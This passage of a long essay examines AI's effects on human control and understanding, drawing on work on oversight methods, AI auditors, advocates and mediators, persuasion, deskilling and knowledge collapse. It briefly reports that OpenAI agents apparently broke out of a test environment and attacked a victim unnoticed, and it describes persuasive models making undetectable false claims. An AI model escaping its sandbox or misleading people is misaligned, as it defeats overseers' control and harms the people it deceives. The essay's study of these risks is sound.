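Governments sometimes adopt a technology before it matures. New York City launched a chatbot that told businesses to break the law, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves describe many of the AI uses at the US Department of Government Efficiency as dubious. They also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI raised far more in donations than professional canvassers did. This counts against the prediction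 but does not refute it, because people often give to charity willingly.

They have changed their minds on some points. They had dismissed the common feeling that AI is spreading unusually fast as a cognitive bias, but in the 2025 guide they say they were wrong. New abilities now reach users at once, so people constantly have to decide whether to adopt them, even if most decide against it. They also wrote there that AI researchers were "nowhere close" to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. Ten months later Narayanan called it achievable in the lab. He still expects its effects outside the lab to be slow, because a better model cannot shorten a clinical trial or rewrite a regulation. But they had conceded in the guide that their thesis was more likely to be wrong if self-improvement succeeded, so his change of view matters more than any of the adoption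 figures.

### Keeping control without understanding the mechanism

On this view, a person who controls a machine needs reliable signals of what it is doing and the power to intervene. She does not need to know how it works inside. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea that a person should approve every decision, because she would soon become a rubber stamp, or a competitor without her would win. They prefer methods from engineering and computer security:

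- Auditors test a system before and during use.
- Monitoring software alerts a person when behaviour departs from what the operator expects.
- Automatic cut-outs stop the system when it crosses a set limit, as stock exchanges now do when prices fall too fast.
- Each system gets only the data and permissions its task requires.
- Designers make actions reversible where they can.

The benefits agency could use all of these. It could bar the agents from stopping any housing payment until a person had looked at the case. The cleaner would then have kept her money in March, even if nobody understood how four institutions' systems had together produced the error.

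Companies also need a reason to use such methods. The essay points out that steamboat operators, mine owners and meatpackers competed by neglecting safety while others were harmed, until regulation made the companies pay for the harm. In self-driving cars, Cruise took more risks than its rival Waymo, lost its licence and fell behind. Social media turned out worse, partly because it is harder to blame a company for a decline in public debate than for a car crash. Loss of influence over institutions is much closer to the social media case, because it doesn't happen on a particular day and no one is obviously responsible.

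The essay also relies on markets to keep people involved, since poorly controlled AI makes too many expensive mistakes. This argument gets weaker as AI gets better. Once the agents make fewer errors than their supervisors, a manager under pressure to save money will see the supervisors as the cost to cut. Narayanan's reply is that policy should prevent a future in which AI owns and runs companies, which he considers "already dystopian" whether or not the AI is aligned. He shares much of the fear behind *Gradual Disempowerment* but thinks people can refuse that future.

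### Resilience instead of central control

Narayanan and Kapoor mostly oppose *nonproliferation*, meaning limits on who may have powerful AI. They favour *resilience*, a society's capacity to absorb harm and keep working. If thousands of services rely on one company's model, they all share its flaws, and whoever controls the model gains power over everyone who needs it. They would therefore spread AI widely and leave control with the people closest to its use, supported by several regulators, better public information, and protection for whistleblowers. They list power concentration and democratic backsliding among the dangers that deserve more attention if AI is a normal technology.

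Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, argue that nuclear controls worked as well as they did because a bomb needs enriched uranium. AI has no comparable bottleneck, and they estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. AI controls strict enough to work might require the state to license every new model and decide what research people may publish.

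They concede that slow adoption gives no protection against misuse, because an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. They also concede that governments have so far done little to build resilience, a record they call "underwhelming". This is a problem for a view that depends on competent, ordinary government. The 2025 essay leaves out military AI, so it does not address the possibility that rulers could stop needing soldiers, which matters a great deal to both views about lost leverage.

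### What makes aviation work

Airline passengers cannot check the wings or the autopilot's software, yet flying on a large airline is extremely safe, partly because of institutions that took decades to build.

| What aviation has | How it works | Does it need people who know the work? |
|---|---|---|
| **Testing** | Regulators certify a design before airlines can carry passengers in it | Yes, to know which failures to look for |
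| **Incident reporting** | American pilots, controllers and mechanics can report mistakes in confidence to a system run by NASA | Yes, because an outsider would not notice a near miss |
| **Recording** | Airliners carry flight data and voice recorders | No |
| **Independent investigators** | A separate US safety board looks for the cause of a crash and does not regulate airlines | Yes |
| **Trained staff** | Pilots practise emergencies in simulators and can fly by hand | Yes |
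| **Power to stop** | A regulator can ground every aircraft of one type | No, but airlines need other aircraft to use |

Both the signals and the power to intervene mattered in the case of Boeing's 737 MAX. Two crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Software had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor, and the pilots' manuals had not explained it. The US regulator had left much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. After the second crash, regulators around the world grounded the aircraft, which did not carry passengers in the United States again until December 2020. The passengers died because the regulator relied too much on the manufacturer and the pilots knew too little, not because they themselves did not understand the software. The recovery depended on engineers outside Boeing who could examine the design, and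 on airlines that had other aircraft.

Four of the six conditions in the table need people who know the work from doing it. Aviation has these people at little extra cost because it already employs thousands of pilots, mechanics and engineers. The benefits agency has dismissed the staff who used to decide claims. It would have to train investigators to decide claims when nobody does that for a living, and whether people can keep such skills without regular practice is a separate empirical question.

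Drug regulation depends less on people who can do the work themselves. A statistician can compare patients who took a drug with patients who did not, without being able to do what the drug does. An agency could manage some of its AI in this way, for instance by checking whether claimants got their money on time. But it would still need somebody who knew how to judge whether a claimant had "good cause" to leave his job.

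### When AI also does the auditing

An agency short of skilled people will be tempted to let a second AI system check the first. Narayanan and Kapoor include such checks among their methods of control, suggesting that simpler, more reliable systems could supervise more capable ones and that AI could help detect deception in other AI.

An auditing system works best when it points to something a person can confirm. If it reports that an employer entered the cleaner's wages a week late, a clerk can check the payroll record. If it reports only that the agents' decisions were reasonable, the agency depends on two systems it cannot check. The second may also miss the same kinds of errors as the first. The agents in the example make 100 errors a day. An auditor with unrelated weaknesses might miss 10 of them, while one built on the same model might miss nearly all of them and report that everything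 was in order.

Narayanan has become more cautious about this. In the keynote, he argues that evaluation is hard to automate because so much of it requires judgement, and that scientists who automated peer review would let AI set the direction of research. He also warns against treating agents as black boxes, because this may lead people to gradually give up control. This warning is hard to reconcile with the claim that control needs only signals and an off switch, since reliable signals seem to require at least some people who understand what they are looking at.

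His own team's tests of AI research depend on such people. In the keynote, he says the team gives AI agents a few thousand dollars and a machine learning problem that human researchers have studied but not yet published on. The agents cannot look up the answer, and the researchers can judge the agents' work because they have thought about the problem for months. He and Kapoor followed the talk in August with *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), which rests on two case studies, too few to show how often such agents fail.

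Signals can also fail at the companies that build AI. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that OpenAI apparently did not know its agents had broken out of a test environment in July 2026 until their victim publicly described the attack days later.

An independent check need not be expensive. Suppose the agency paid 20 people to decide 200 randomly chosen claims a day, 2% of the total, without seeing the agents' decisions. Over 250 working days they would check 50,000 claims and, if the agents were wrong 1% of the time, find about 500 errors. That would be enough to measure the error rate to within about a tenth of a percentage point. The agency would also keep 20 people who knew how to decide a claim and could tell a newspaper if something went wrong. But they could not stop payments by going on strike, as the 1,000 caseworkers could,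 and a minister looking for savings could abolish all 20 posts without delaying any payments.

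## The view that AI can give people more understanding and influence

The 20 people in that independent check could tell the agency how often its agents go wrong, but they could not take up individual claimants' cases, and few claimants have ever had anyone to do that. Suppose the cleaner lost $600, and a lawyer would need five hours at $200 an hour to trace the error. Recovering the $600 would cost her $1,000, so it would make sense to give up. A company disputing a $6 million tax bill would readily hire the lawyer. The hopeful view is that AI makes expert help cheap enough for ordinary people to get a statute explained, dispute a hospital bill, compare the parties' policies or have an agent negotiate for them.

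*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) calls such systems potential "epistemic levelers". When someone consults a lawyer, doctor or broker, their agent could explain the jargon, look for conflicts of interest and suggest questions to ask. This is a forecast by researchers at Google, which sells AI systems. There is also some direct evidence that AI can improve understanding. Luettgau and colleagues (2026) found that conversations with AI increased people's political knowledge, but only as much as searching the internet did.

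### An advocate for the cleaner

If the cleaner had an AI agent of her own, it might handle her appeal like this:

1. It reads the decision letter and tells her, in the language she speaks at home, which rule the agency applied.
2. It requests the records behind the decision from her employers, the tax office and the bank.
3. It compares the dates and finds the late wage entry and the mislabelled loan repayment.
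4. It asks the employer and the bank to correct their records.
5. It sends the corrected records to the agency's agent, with the section of the statute that says when wages count.
6. The agency's agent restores the payment, or gives a reason for refusing that she can take to a tribunal.

A good caseworker could have done some of this, but would have seen only his own agency's file. The appeal still depends on law as much as on software, because the employer and the bank must be legally required to answer her agent, and someone must have the authority to restore the payment.

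Other proposals give personal agents a wider range of tasks. An agent could filter what its owner reads, hide her online activity from companies that track her, or warn her if a companion chatbot is trying to change her political views. A tenants' association with no paid staff could use agents to consult every member before a planning hearing and then present their case.

### What would make an advocate trustworthy

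Hardwig's layperson trusted an expert who was competent, honest and open to correction by peers. Marchal and colleagues set similar conditions for AI agents.

An agent must first be competent in its field, and experts should test this competence before many people rely on it. Most current tests of factual accuracy use a fixed set of questions, but Marchal's team wants tests of whether an agent keeps up as facts change. An agent that advises people on benefits could get a perfect score in January and give harmful advice in April because the legislature changed the income limit in March.

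Its claims must also be *falsifiable*, meaning that it sets out its evidence so that someone could prove it wrong, and states what would change its conclusion. The cleaner's agent could tell her that the appeal will fail if her employer really did pay her in March, and she could check her bank statement. The researchers admit that the reasoning current models write out is often plausible but doesn't faithfully describe how they reached the answer. This hardly matters for the cleaner, because the payroll record shows whether she was paid, however her agent reached its answer. It would matter much more in a dispute about "good cause", which can't be resolved by checking a record.

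The remaining condition is honest conduct, which includes admitting ignorance and revising a belief when the evidence changes. Current models tend to be overconfident, and an overconfident advocate could persuade its owner to pursue a hopeless appeal or drop a good one.

A competent and honest agent might still be working for someone else. An advocate must therefore also be loyal, putting its owner's interests first within the law. Its owner also needs several providers to choose from, so that she can dismiss one she distrusts. Loyalty is harder to test than competence, because an adviser could give excellent advice in 99 cases and hold back in the hundredth, where its maker has something to lose. Marchal and colleagues suggest that agents carry verifiable credentials, which might name their owner or developer. The cleaner could learn from a credential that the agency's software supplier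 also built her adviser, but not whether this affected the advice.

### AI as a mediator

An advocate can help one person use the existing rules, but changing the rules requires people to agree on what they want, which takes time. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* describes how patients, doctors and advocates in the United States reformed the system for allocating donated kidneys. Over 20 years and many rounds of consultation, they arrived at a formula that weighs ten variables. Both medical practitioners and patient groups praised it.

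The political scientist James Fishkin argues that democracies struggle to combine mass participation, equal influence and careful discussion. An election gives millions of people an equal vote without much discussion, while a citizens' assembly gives only a few dozen people an equal voice and time to think. AI might make it easier to combine all three if it could mediate discussions among far more people than a human can.

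Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. About five people each privately write a paragraph on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and another predicts how each person would rank them. The system uses these predictions as votes in a simulated election and shows the group the leading statements. The participants then rank those statements themselves and write criticisms of the winner, which the system uses to revise it.

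The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. In 75 groups, one member acted as mediator and could earn a generous bonus for writing statements that the group preferred. The other members chose the machine's statement over the human's 56% of the time, a modest lead over mediators who were trained for the task but were not professionals.

The process also reduced disagreement. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions did not move closer to agreement. The statements still reflected minority opinions. Minorities made up 29% of a divided group on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. The team repeated the procedure with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. Support for reducing the number of people in prison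 rose from 60% to 75%, while opinions on Brexit did not change.

These results may owe more to the procedure than to AI. An exploratory analysis found similar convergence in rounds where the human mediator's statement won. The system also doesn't check facts, so a misinformed group could produce a well-written but misinformed statement. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* warns that the predicted votes may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English. Their opinions could then count for less without anyone having decided that they should.

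Later evidence is less encouraging. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) reports two experiments in which 879 people, in groups of three, discussed by text how to divide real money among charities. AI facilitators did not significantly improve consensus, but participants preferred having one, mainly because they felt it made the discussion more inclusive. Neither the surveys nor the transcripts showed more equal participation, and the AI measurably steered the groups. These results show that people can feel included without having any more say. They do not overturn the earlier result, because the Habermas Machine dealt with each person privately instead of joining a live conversation.

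Public bodies have tried related methods with many more people. In early 2025, nearly 8,000 residents in and around Bowling Green, Kentucky, took part in an online consultation on the area's future. They cast more than a million votes on about 4,000 ideas, and AI software from Google's Jigsaw unit helped summarise the results. Officials learned what residents agreed on but were not obliged to act on it.

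An AI mediator can handle many opinions, but people still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. *Habermolt* (2026) therefore proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf, so that a million people could take part without each spending an evening on it. But people often work out what they want by arguing with others, as Dewey thought, and many participants in the Habermas Machine experiments changed their positions during the process. A representative briefed beforehand might reach a compromise that the person it represents would have accepted only after hearing the discussion.

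### Bargaining among thousands

In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), the economist Ronald Coase argued that people could settle many conflicts privately if bargaining cost nothing. Séb Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025) suggests that AI agents could lower the cost enough for very large numbers of people to do this. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) likewise predicts that agents will make searching, negotiating and contracting in markets much cheaper, but will also create new problems such as congestion.

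Suppose a depot makes $1,500 a month from night deliveries that disturb 400 households, each of which would pay $5 a month for quiet. If each household paid $4, the depot would receive $1,600 to stop, and everyone would be better off. Today nobody would organise 400 signatures and payments for that, but if every household had an AI agent, the agents could agree on it overnight.

Even if bargaining were easy, people would still be tempted to cheat. A household could tell its agent to claim that it sleeps through the noise and let the neighbours pay. If more than 25 households did this, the $4 payments would no longer cover the depot's loss. The law also decides who pays. If the households had a legal right to quiet, the depot would have to offer them $2,000 to give it up, which it could not afford. The nights would be quiet either way, but with that right the households would keep their $1,600.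 People can bargain only with the money and rights they already have, and the cleaner has nothing the benefits agency wants to buy.

### When the adviser is very persuasive

A system that explains things well may also be good at changing people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of the persuasion study published in June, reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a person without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. The models, which were instructed to persuade by giving information, moved people's ratings about 13 points further than a chat about a neutral topic did.

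| Human persuaders | Effect compared with a neutral chat (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but this did not significantly improve their results. The AI lost its lead only when the researchers made it write at human speed and length, about 55 words a message instead of 294. It then made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral chat, AI raised about 21 pence more per person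 and canvassers raised about 7 pence more.

Most of the effect had faded when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later. Only 1.9 of the original 12.9 points remained, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations. The participants were also paid volunteers talking to strangers. An adviser that someone consults every day might have a more lasting influence, but the study did not test this.

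The findings on accuracy are more worrying. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and just as strongly associated with the feeling of having learned a lot. People were almost completely unable to tell when their partner was making things up. If the cleaner's adviser gave her 30 reasons not to appeal, half of them wrong, she might drop the case and feel well informed. The adviser was supposed to make her more independent, but in this case it would have done the opposite.

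Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that persuasive AI could leave citizens better informed, since much political campaigning is already selective or misleading. In their experiments, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate. Audiences could not tell which were more accurate, so Hackenburg and colleagues think accuracy will depend mostly on the companies that build and deploy the models.

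### Who owns the advocate

*Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) warns that if the companies that dominate search, communication and online shopping also control people's AI agents, they will gain more power to track their users and keep them from leaving. It calls for capable models that these companies do not own, common technical standards, and rules that protect competition.

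Professional rules generally forbid a lawyer to act for both sides in a dispute. A government could apply a similar rule to AI and bar an agency's AI supplier from also providing AI advocates to claimants. The rule would be hard to enforce if the two products came from different firms but ran on the same underlying model. A state-funded advocate, modelled on legal aid, would avoid commercial conflicts. Its funding would come from the government it argued against, but legal aid lawyers manage the same conflict through professional independence.

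Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if both sides in a contest had the best models, the suppliers could still influence the result by deciding which positions their models will argue for. For example, the cleaner's AI advocate might win her appeal but then refuse to help her organise a campaign against the rule, because its maker avoids politics.

### When the other side has a better agent

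The agency will probably have a stronger model than the cleaner, or at least more money to spend on running it. How much this matters depends on the kind of dispute. In her appeal, the agency's AI agent cannot refute the date in the payroll file, so a weaker model may be enough for her if the tribunal has to follow the record. She also started with no help, and the first few hours of competent advice are usually more useful than later ones.

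Differences between the two sides' AI agents matter more when the outcome doesn't depend on a record, as in lobbying or haggling. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) had AI agents negotiate purchases for consumers and merchants, and found that different models got significantly different results for the people they represented. A tenant negotiating with a large landlord's agent might do better with her own agent than alone, but her bargaining position could still weaken if the landlord gains more from AI than she does.

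AI advocates could also generate more appeals than an institution can hear. Suppose the benefits agency refuses 2,000 of its 10,000 daily claims, and 100 of those claimants now appeal. If AI advocates made appealing free, nearly all 2,000 might do so. The 20 reviewers each decide ten claims a day, so at that rate the agency would need 200 people to hear the appeals. It would be tempted to hand appeals to another AI system or to restrict the right to appeal. Marchal and colleagues suggest that when two trusted agents disagree, a third could examine their logs and decide between them. That would be fast, but all three participants in the appeal would be machines.

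### Winning without understanding

Suppose none of this goes wrong, and the cleaner's loyal, competent advocate gets her payment restored within minutes without her ever reading the letter. She can contest decisions more easily but understands them no better, because she has deferred to her assistant, as Danaher feared. Marchal and colleagues want agents to support people's reasoning instead of replacing it, for example by asking a user what she thinks of her notes before offering to turn them into an essay. They concede that users may find this unhelpful or pedantic. It would be unreasonable to make someone whose rent is due on Friday study benefits law before she gets her money.

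Her loss of understanding matters more when many people are in her position. If 3,000 people with two employers lose a payment each year, and their AI advocates quietly fix every case, none of them has much reason to ask why it keeps happening. The caseworkers might have noticed the pattern. The advocates could find it too, if their owners let them compare cases. They could then tell all 3,000 people that they share the same problem and help them draft a change to the law. The claimants would understand something about the system that none of them could have learned from her own file. This is probably the strongest version of the hopeful view.

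People with AI advocates would still need the legislature to listen. An advocate can make better use of its owner's votes and legal rights, but it can't give the state a reason to preserve them. If the legislature decided to abolish appeals, three million agents could each send in a well-argued objection, and the legislature could have its own AI summarise them by the next morning and still go ahead.

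## Whether people who rely on AI can still check its work

Most of the safeguards described so far depend on somebody noticing when an AI system is wrong. The benefits agency has reviewers for this, and the cleaner is supposed to notice if her own advocate misleads her. Imagine three of the agency's reviewers. Anna decided claims for ten years as a caseworker, but since then she has only read the agents' decisions and is out of practice. Ben joined after the agents arrived and has never decided a claim. Carla could still decide any claim correctly, but she doesn't have time to properly check the 100 she has to approve before lunch.

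*Deskilling* means losing a skill, or failing to acquire one, because a machine does the work, so it covers both Anna and Ben. Training could help them, but Carla needs fewer cases or more colleagues.

### Accepting answers that people could have corrected

Even a skilled reviewer with plenty of time can miss an error because of *automation bias*, the tendency to give a machine's answer more weight than it deserves. People may accept a wrong answer, or fail to look for a problem because the machine did not flag one.

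In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists classify mammograms after seeing a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct only about 20% of the time, and even the most experienced were correct only about 46% of the time.

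If 1% of decisions are wrong, a reviewer at the agency who checks five a day will encounter about one error a month. She has good reason to expect the next decision to be right, and she gets little practice at spotting wrong ones. She would get even less practice if the agents were more accurate.

### Do doctors lose skill when they use AI?

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel with a camera. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software to mark possible growths on the screen. They compared examinations that 19 experienced doctors did *without* the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, the share in which they found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer,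 fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations before to 22.4% of 648 after.

That is six fewer patients in every 100, with an uncertainty range of about two to ten. But the researchers did not assign patients at random, so the patients examined without AI after its introduction may have differed from those examined before it. The season or another change at the centres could also explain part of the fall.

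A larger Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

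| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Six with more than 1,000 earlier colonoscopies** | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| **Seven with 100 to 1,000** | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they used it. After the doctors stopped using it, neither group differed significantly from its starting level. Six doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed the same.

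Both studies may be right. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI by the final measurement, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other patients. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once the AI is gone. That would be reassuring for a hospital whose system breaks down for a month, but less so for the benefits agency, whose reviewers work alongside the agents every day, as the Polish doctors did.

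The Norwegian finding of "no deskilling" is also less certain than it sounds. AI did not improve the experienced doctors' results, so they may never have relied on it much. By a rough conversion of the reported uncertainty range, their detection rate could have fallen to about 23%, nearly as large a drop as the Polish one, without the trial being able to show it. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

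Doctors who learn with AI from the start might even do better. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that trainees who had learned with the software later scored higher on quality measures than those trained conventionally. The study was retrospective and included only six doctors, so differences in talent could easily explain the result.

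### Learning a skill with AI

Ben's problem is easier to study, because researchers can randomly give some learners AI and then test everyone without it. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) did this with 52 programmers, most of whom had at least seven years' experience. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using Trio, a Python library that was new to them. Half could use a chat assistant, built on GPT-4o, that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

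The AI group scored 17% lower, a difference of about two letter grades, and did not finish significantly faster. The largest gap was on questions about finding errors in code, according to the trade publication PPC Land. Programmers without AI had run into three times as many errors during the tasks and had to fix them on their own.

Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns:

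| What the programmer did | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Let the AI write the code, then asked questions until they understood it | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 22 min | 65% |
| Had the AI do everything | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions and gradually handed over the work | 22 min | 35% |
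| Relied on the AI to find and fix errors | 31 min | 24% |

Only 26 people had access to the AI, so each row describes just a few of them. They also chose how they worked, and curious programmers may both ask more questions and do better on quizzes.

Shen and Tamkin's quiz concentrated on reading code, finding errors and understanding the concepts, because people need those skills to supervise an AI. They left out writing code, anticipating the objection that nobody needs to learn Trio if AI can write the code, just as few people need long division.

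Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, come closer to showing that the kind of help matters. They randomly assigned classes at a Turkish high school, with nearly 1,000 pupils in all, to practise mathematics with only their books and notes, with an ordinary chat interface to GPT-4, or with a version that gave hints prepared with teachers and held back the answers.

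During practice, pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than those with books, and pupils with the tutor scored 127% higher. In the exam that followed, without AI, the chatbot group scored 17% lower than the book group, while the tutor group did about as well as the book group. The tutor's hints prevented the harm, but the tutor group's gains in practice did not carry over into the exam. The study covered a few sessions at one school and used a model from 2023.

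Later trials have had mixed results. Liu (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, reports experiments with 1,222 people on tasks such as mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. AI improved their results at first, but when they later worked without it, they did worse and were more likely to give up. An overview of such trials, *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), notes that the harm was concentrated among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints.

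The same overview describes a trial by Contractor and Reyes with the opposite result. Among 211 people who took supervised tests, those who had been able to use an assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher without it than those who had not, enough to move an average person from the 50th to about the 61st percentile. Most of the gain remained a week later. It came mainly from people who had asked the assistant to explain things, while those who had it write text for them lost their gains once they could no longer use it. In a trial with 117 people, Fan and colleagues found that ChatGPT improved essays but made no detectable difference to what the writers learned.

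The trials suggest that people learn less when AI gives them finished answers, but can learn as much or more when it explains. None followed anyone long enough to show whether a person who starts a career with AI, as Ben did, eventually catches up.

### Advice that no quiz can mark

Much of what people ask AI has no known correct answer to check against. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study from Anthropic, examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. It used automated analysis to look for signs that a conversation could lead users to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act against their own values.

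Conversations with a severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality were rare, at about one in 1,300. For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, that rate implies about 76,000 such conversations daily. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. Software development made up around 40% of use and carried very little risk of distortion. The risk was higher in personal matters such as relationships. Users tended to rate the riskier conversations more highly, so their satisfaction would be a poor warning signal.

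The study mainly measured the potential for harm, and actual harm was even rarer in the transcripts. A transcript can't show whether the user later talked to a friend and changed her mind. The figures cover individuals using a chatbot, so they provide little evidence of whether a trained reviewer would notice a mistake at work.

### How good advice could leave everyone knowing less

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) uses a mathematical model to explore what happens to a society in which nearly everyone gets good advice from AI, which experiments on individuals cannot show. The paper presents no original data.

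In the model, a good decision needs both general knowledge, which is useful to everyone, and context-specific knowledge, which concerns one person's situation. For someone investing her savings, general knowledge includes how shares differ from government bonds, and context-specific knowledge includes how soon she will need the money. People learn both at once. Someone who reads about investing to plan her own retirement also learns general facts and adds a little to what her community knows. But she studies for her own benefit and gains almost nothing from that contribution.

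When an AI adviser tells someone what suits her situation, she reasonably studies less, and her decision may be better than before. But she also adds less to the community's stock of general knowledge, while existing knowledge goes out of date as the world changes. The next cohort therefore inherits a smaller stock. Because details about one's own situation are hard to use without general knowledge, they gain less from studying and study even less.

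The central equation is short:

1/X₂ = 1/(X₁ + E) + S

Here X₁ is the current stock of general knowledge, X₂ is the next cohort's stock, E is the amount everyone's studying adds to the stock, and S is how fast the world changes. Suppose X₁ = 1, E = 1 and S = 0.5. Then 1/X₂ = 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the stock stays at 1. If good AI advice halves E, the stock falls to about 0.86. Studying then becomes less rewarding, which reduces E further.

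Whether the decline stops depends on the elasticity of effort, which is how sharply people cut back on studying when the reward for studying falls. At an elasticity of 4, a 10% fall in the reward cuts effort by about 34%, since 0.9⁴ is roughly 0.66.

- **Below 4**, knowledge settles at a lower level but does not collapse, although more accurate AI keeps lowering that level.
- **Above 4**, there is a tipping point. A society that starts with too little general knowledge slides towards none, and if AI advice is accurate enough, every society does.

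The number 4 comes from comparing the effort needed to keep the stock X from shrinking with the effort people choose, when X is close to zero. The effort needed is proportional to X², and the effort people choose is proportional to X raised to half the elasticity. With an elasticity of 6, the chosen effort is proportional to X³, which is less than X² for a small enough X, so people do too little to maintain the stock.

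Collapse can happen in this model even though the AI's advice is honest and people know exactly how accurate it is. Welfare rises at first as AI becomes more accurate, but eventually falls because further gains in accuracy improve each decision only slightly, while the loss of shared knowledge hurts everyone.

The prediction of a trap therefore depends mostly on the elasticity. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) points out that nobody has measured it. Acemoglu and colleagues themselves note that professional standards can lower it, since a medical student, for example, has to pass her exams however good the hospital's AI is.

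The fall to zero also depends on the basic model's assumption that AI contributes nothing to general knowledge. The paper shows that if AI makes its own discoveries, knowledge can still fall to a low level but no longer vanishes. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that each cohort in the model is identical and leaves before the next arrives. Real societies have older people who keep teaching, and she argues that including them would change the results about stability.

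Some evidence supports the early steps. Public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, fell by 25% as people turned to AI. This drop fits the model's account of people contributing less, but we can't conclude from it that programmers collectively know less, because some of the lost posts may have repeated old questions and programmers can share what they learn elsewhere.

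The proposed cure, in the range where collapse is possible, is for regulators to suspend personalised AI advice until knowledge recovers and then permanently limit its accuracy. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* calls this politically infeasible, and it is hard to imagine a government telling patients that their AI doctor must be less accurate for the sake of future generations. Better pooling of what people learn is a milder measure, and in the model it always helps. Using a related model, *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) finds that AI systems trained on local or specialised material improve learning, and that replacing them with one global system makes learning worse in at least one respect.

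### Enough skill but too little time

Carla has the skill to check the agents, but there are too many decisions. Suppose the agency employs 40 reviewers like her. A full review means tracing a claim through the records of the tax office, the bank and the employers, and each reviewer can do five a day. Together they check 200 of the day's 10,000 decisions, or 2%. If 1% of all decisions are wrong, their reviews cover about two of the day's 100 errors, and the other 98 go out unreviewed. Reviewing every decision would take 2,000 people, twice the number of caseworkers the agents replaced.

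The agency could make better use of the 40 reviewers by sending them the most suspicious cases. If 10% of those were wrong, the reviewers would see 20 errors a day instead of two. But the agency would need a way to identify suspicious cases, and it would still miss any kind of error it did not already know to look for. It could also ask each reviewer to look quickly at 50 cases a day. Together they would then see a fifth of all decisions, but a quick look at the cleaner's file would have shown four sets of records that seemed to be in order.

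In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a company that set out in June 2025 to double its engineers' output with AI. They examined 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers. A pull request is a proposed change to software that a colleague normally reviews before it takes effect. The company reached its target after ten months. By then, the number of pull requests had risen to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers had risen to only 1.5 times its early-2025 level.

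The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Changes on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21% of the total. Applied to the growth in volume, these shares give a rough picture of what happened to human attention:

| For every 100 changes at the start | At the start | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
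| **All changes** | 100 | 310 |
| **Reviewed by a person** | 89 | about 211 |
| **With a written comment from a reviewer** | 39 | about 65 |
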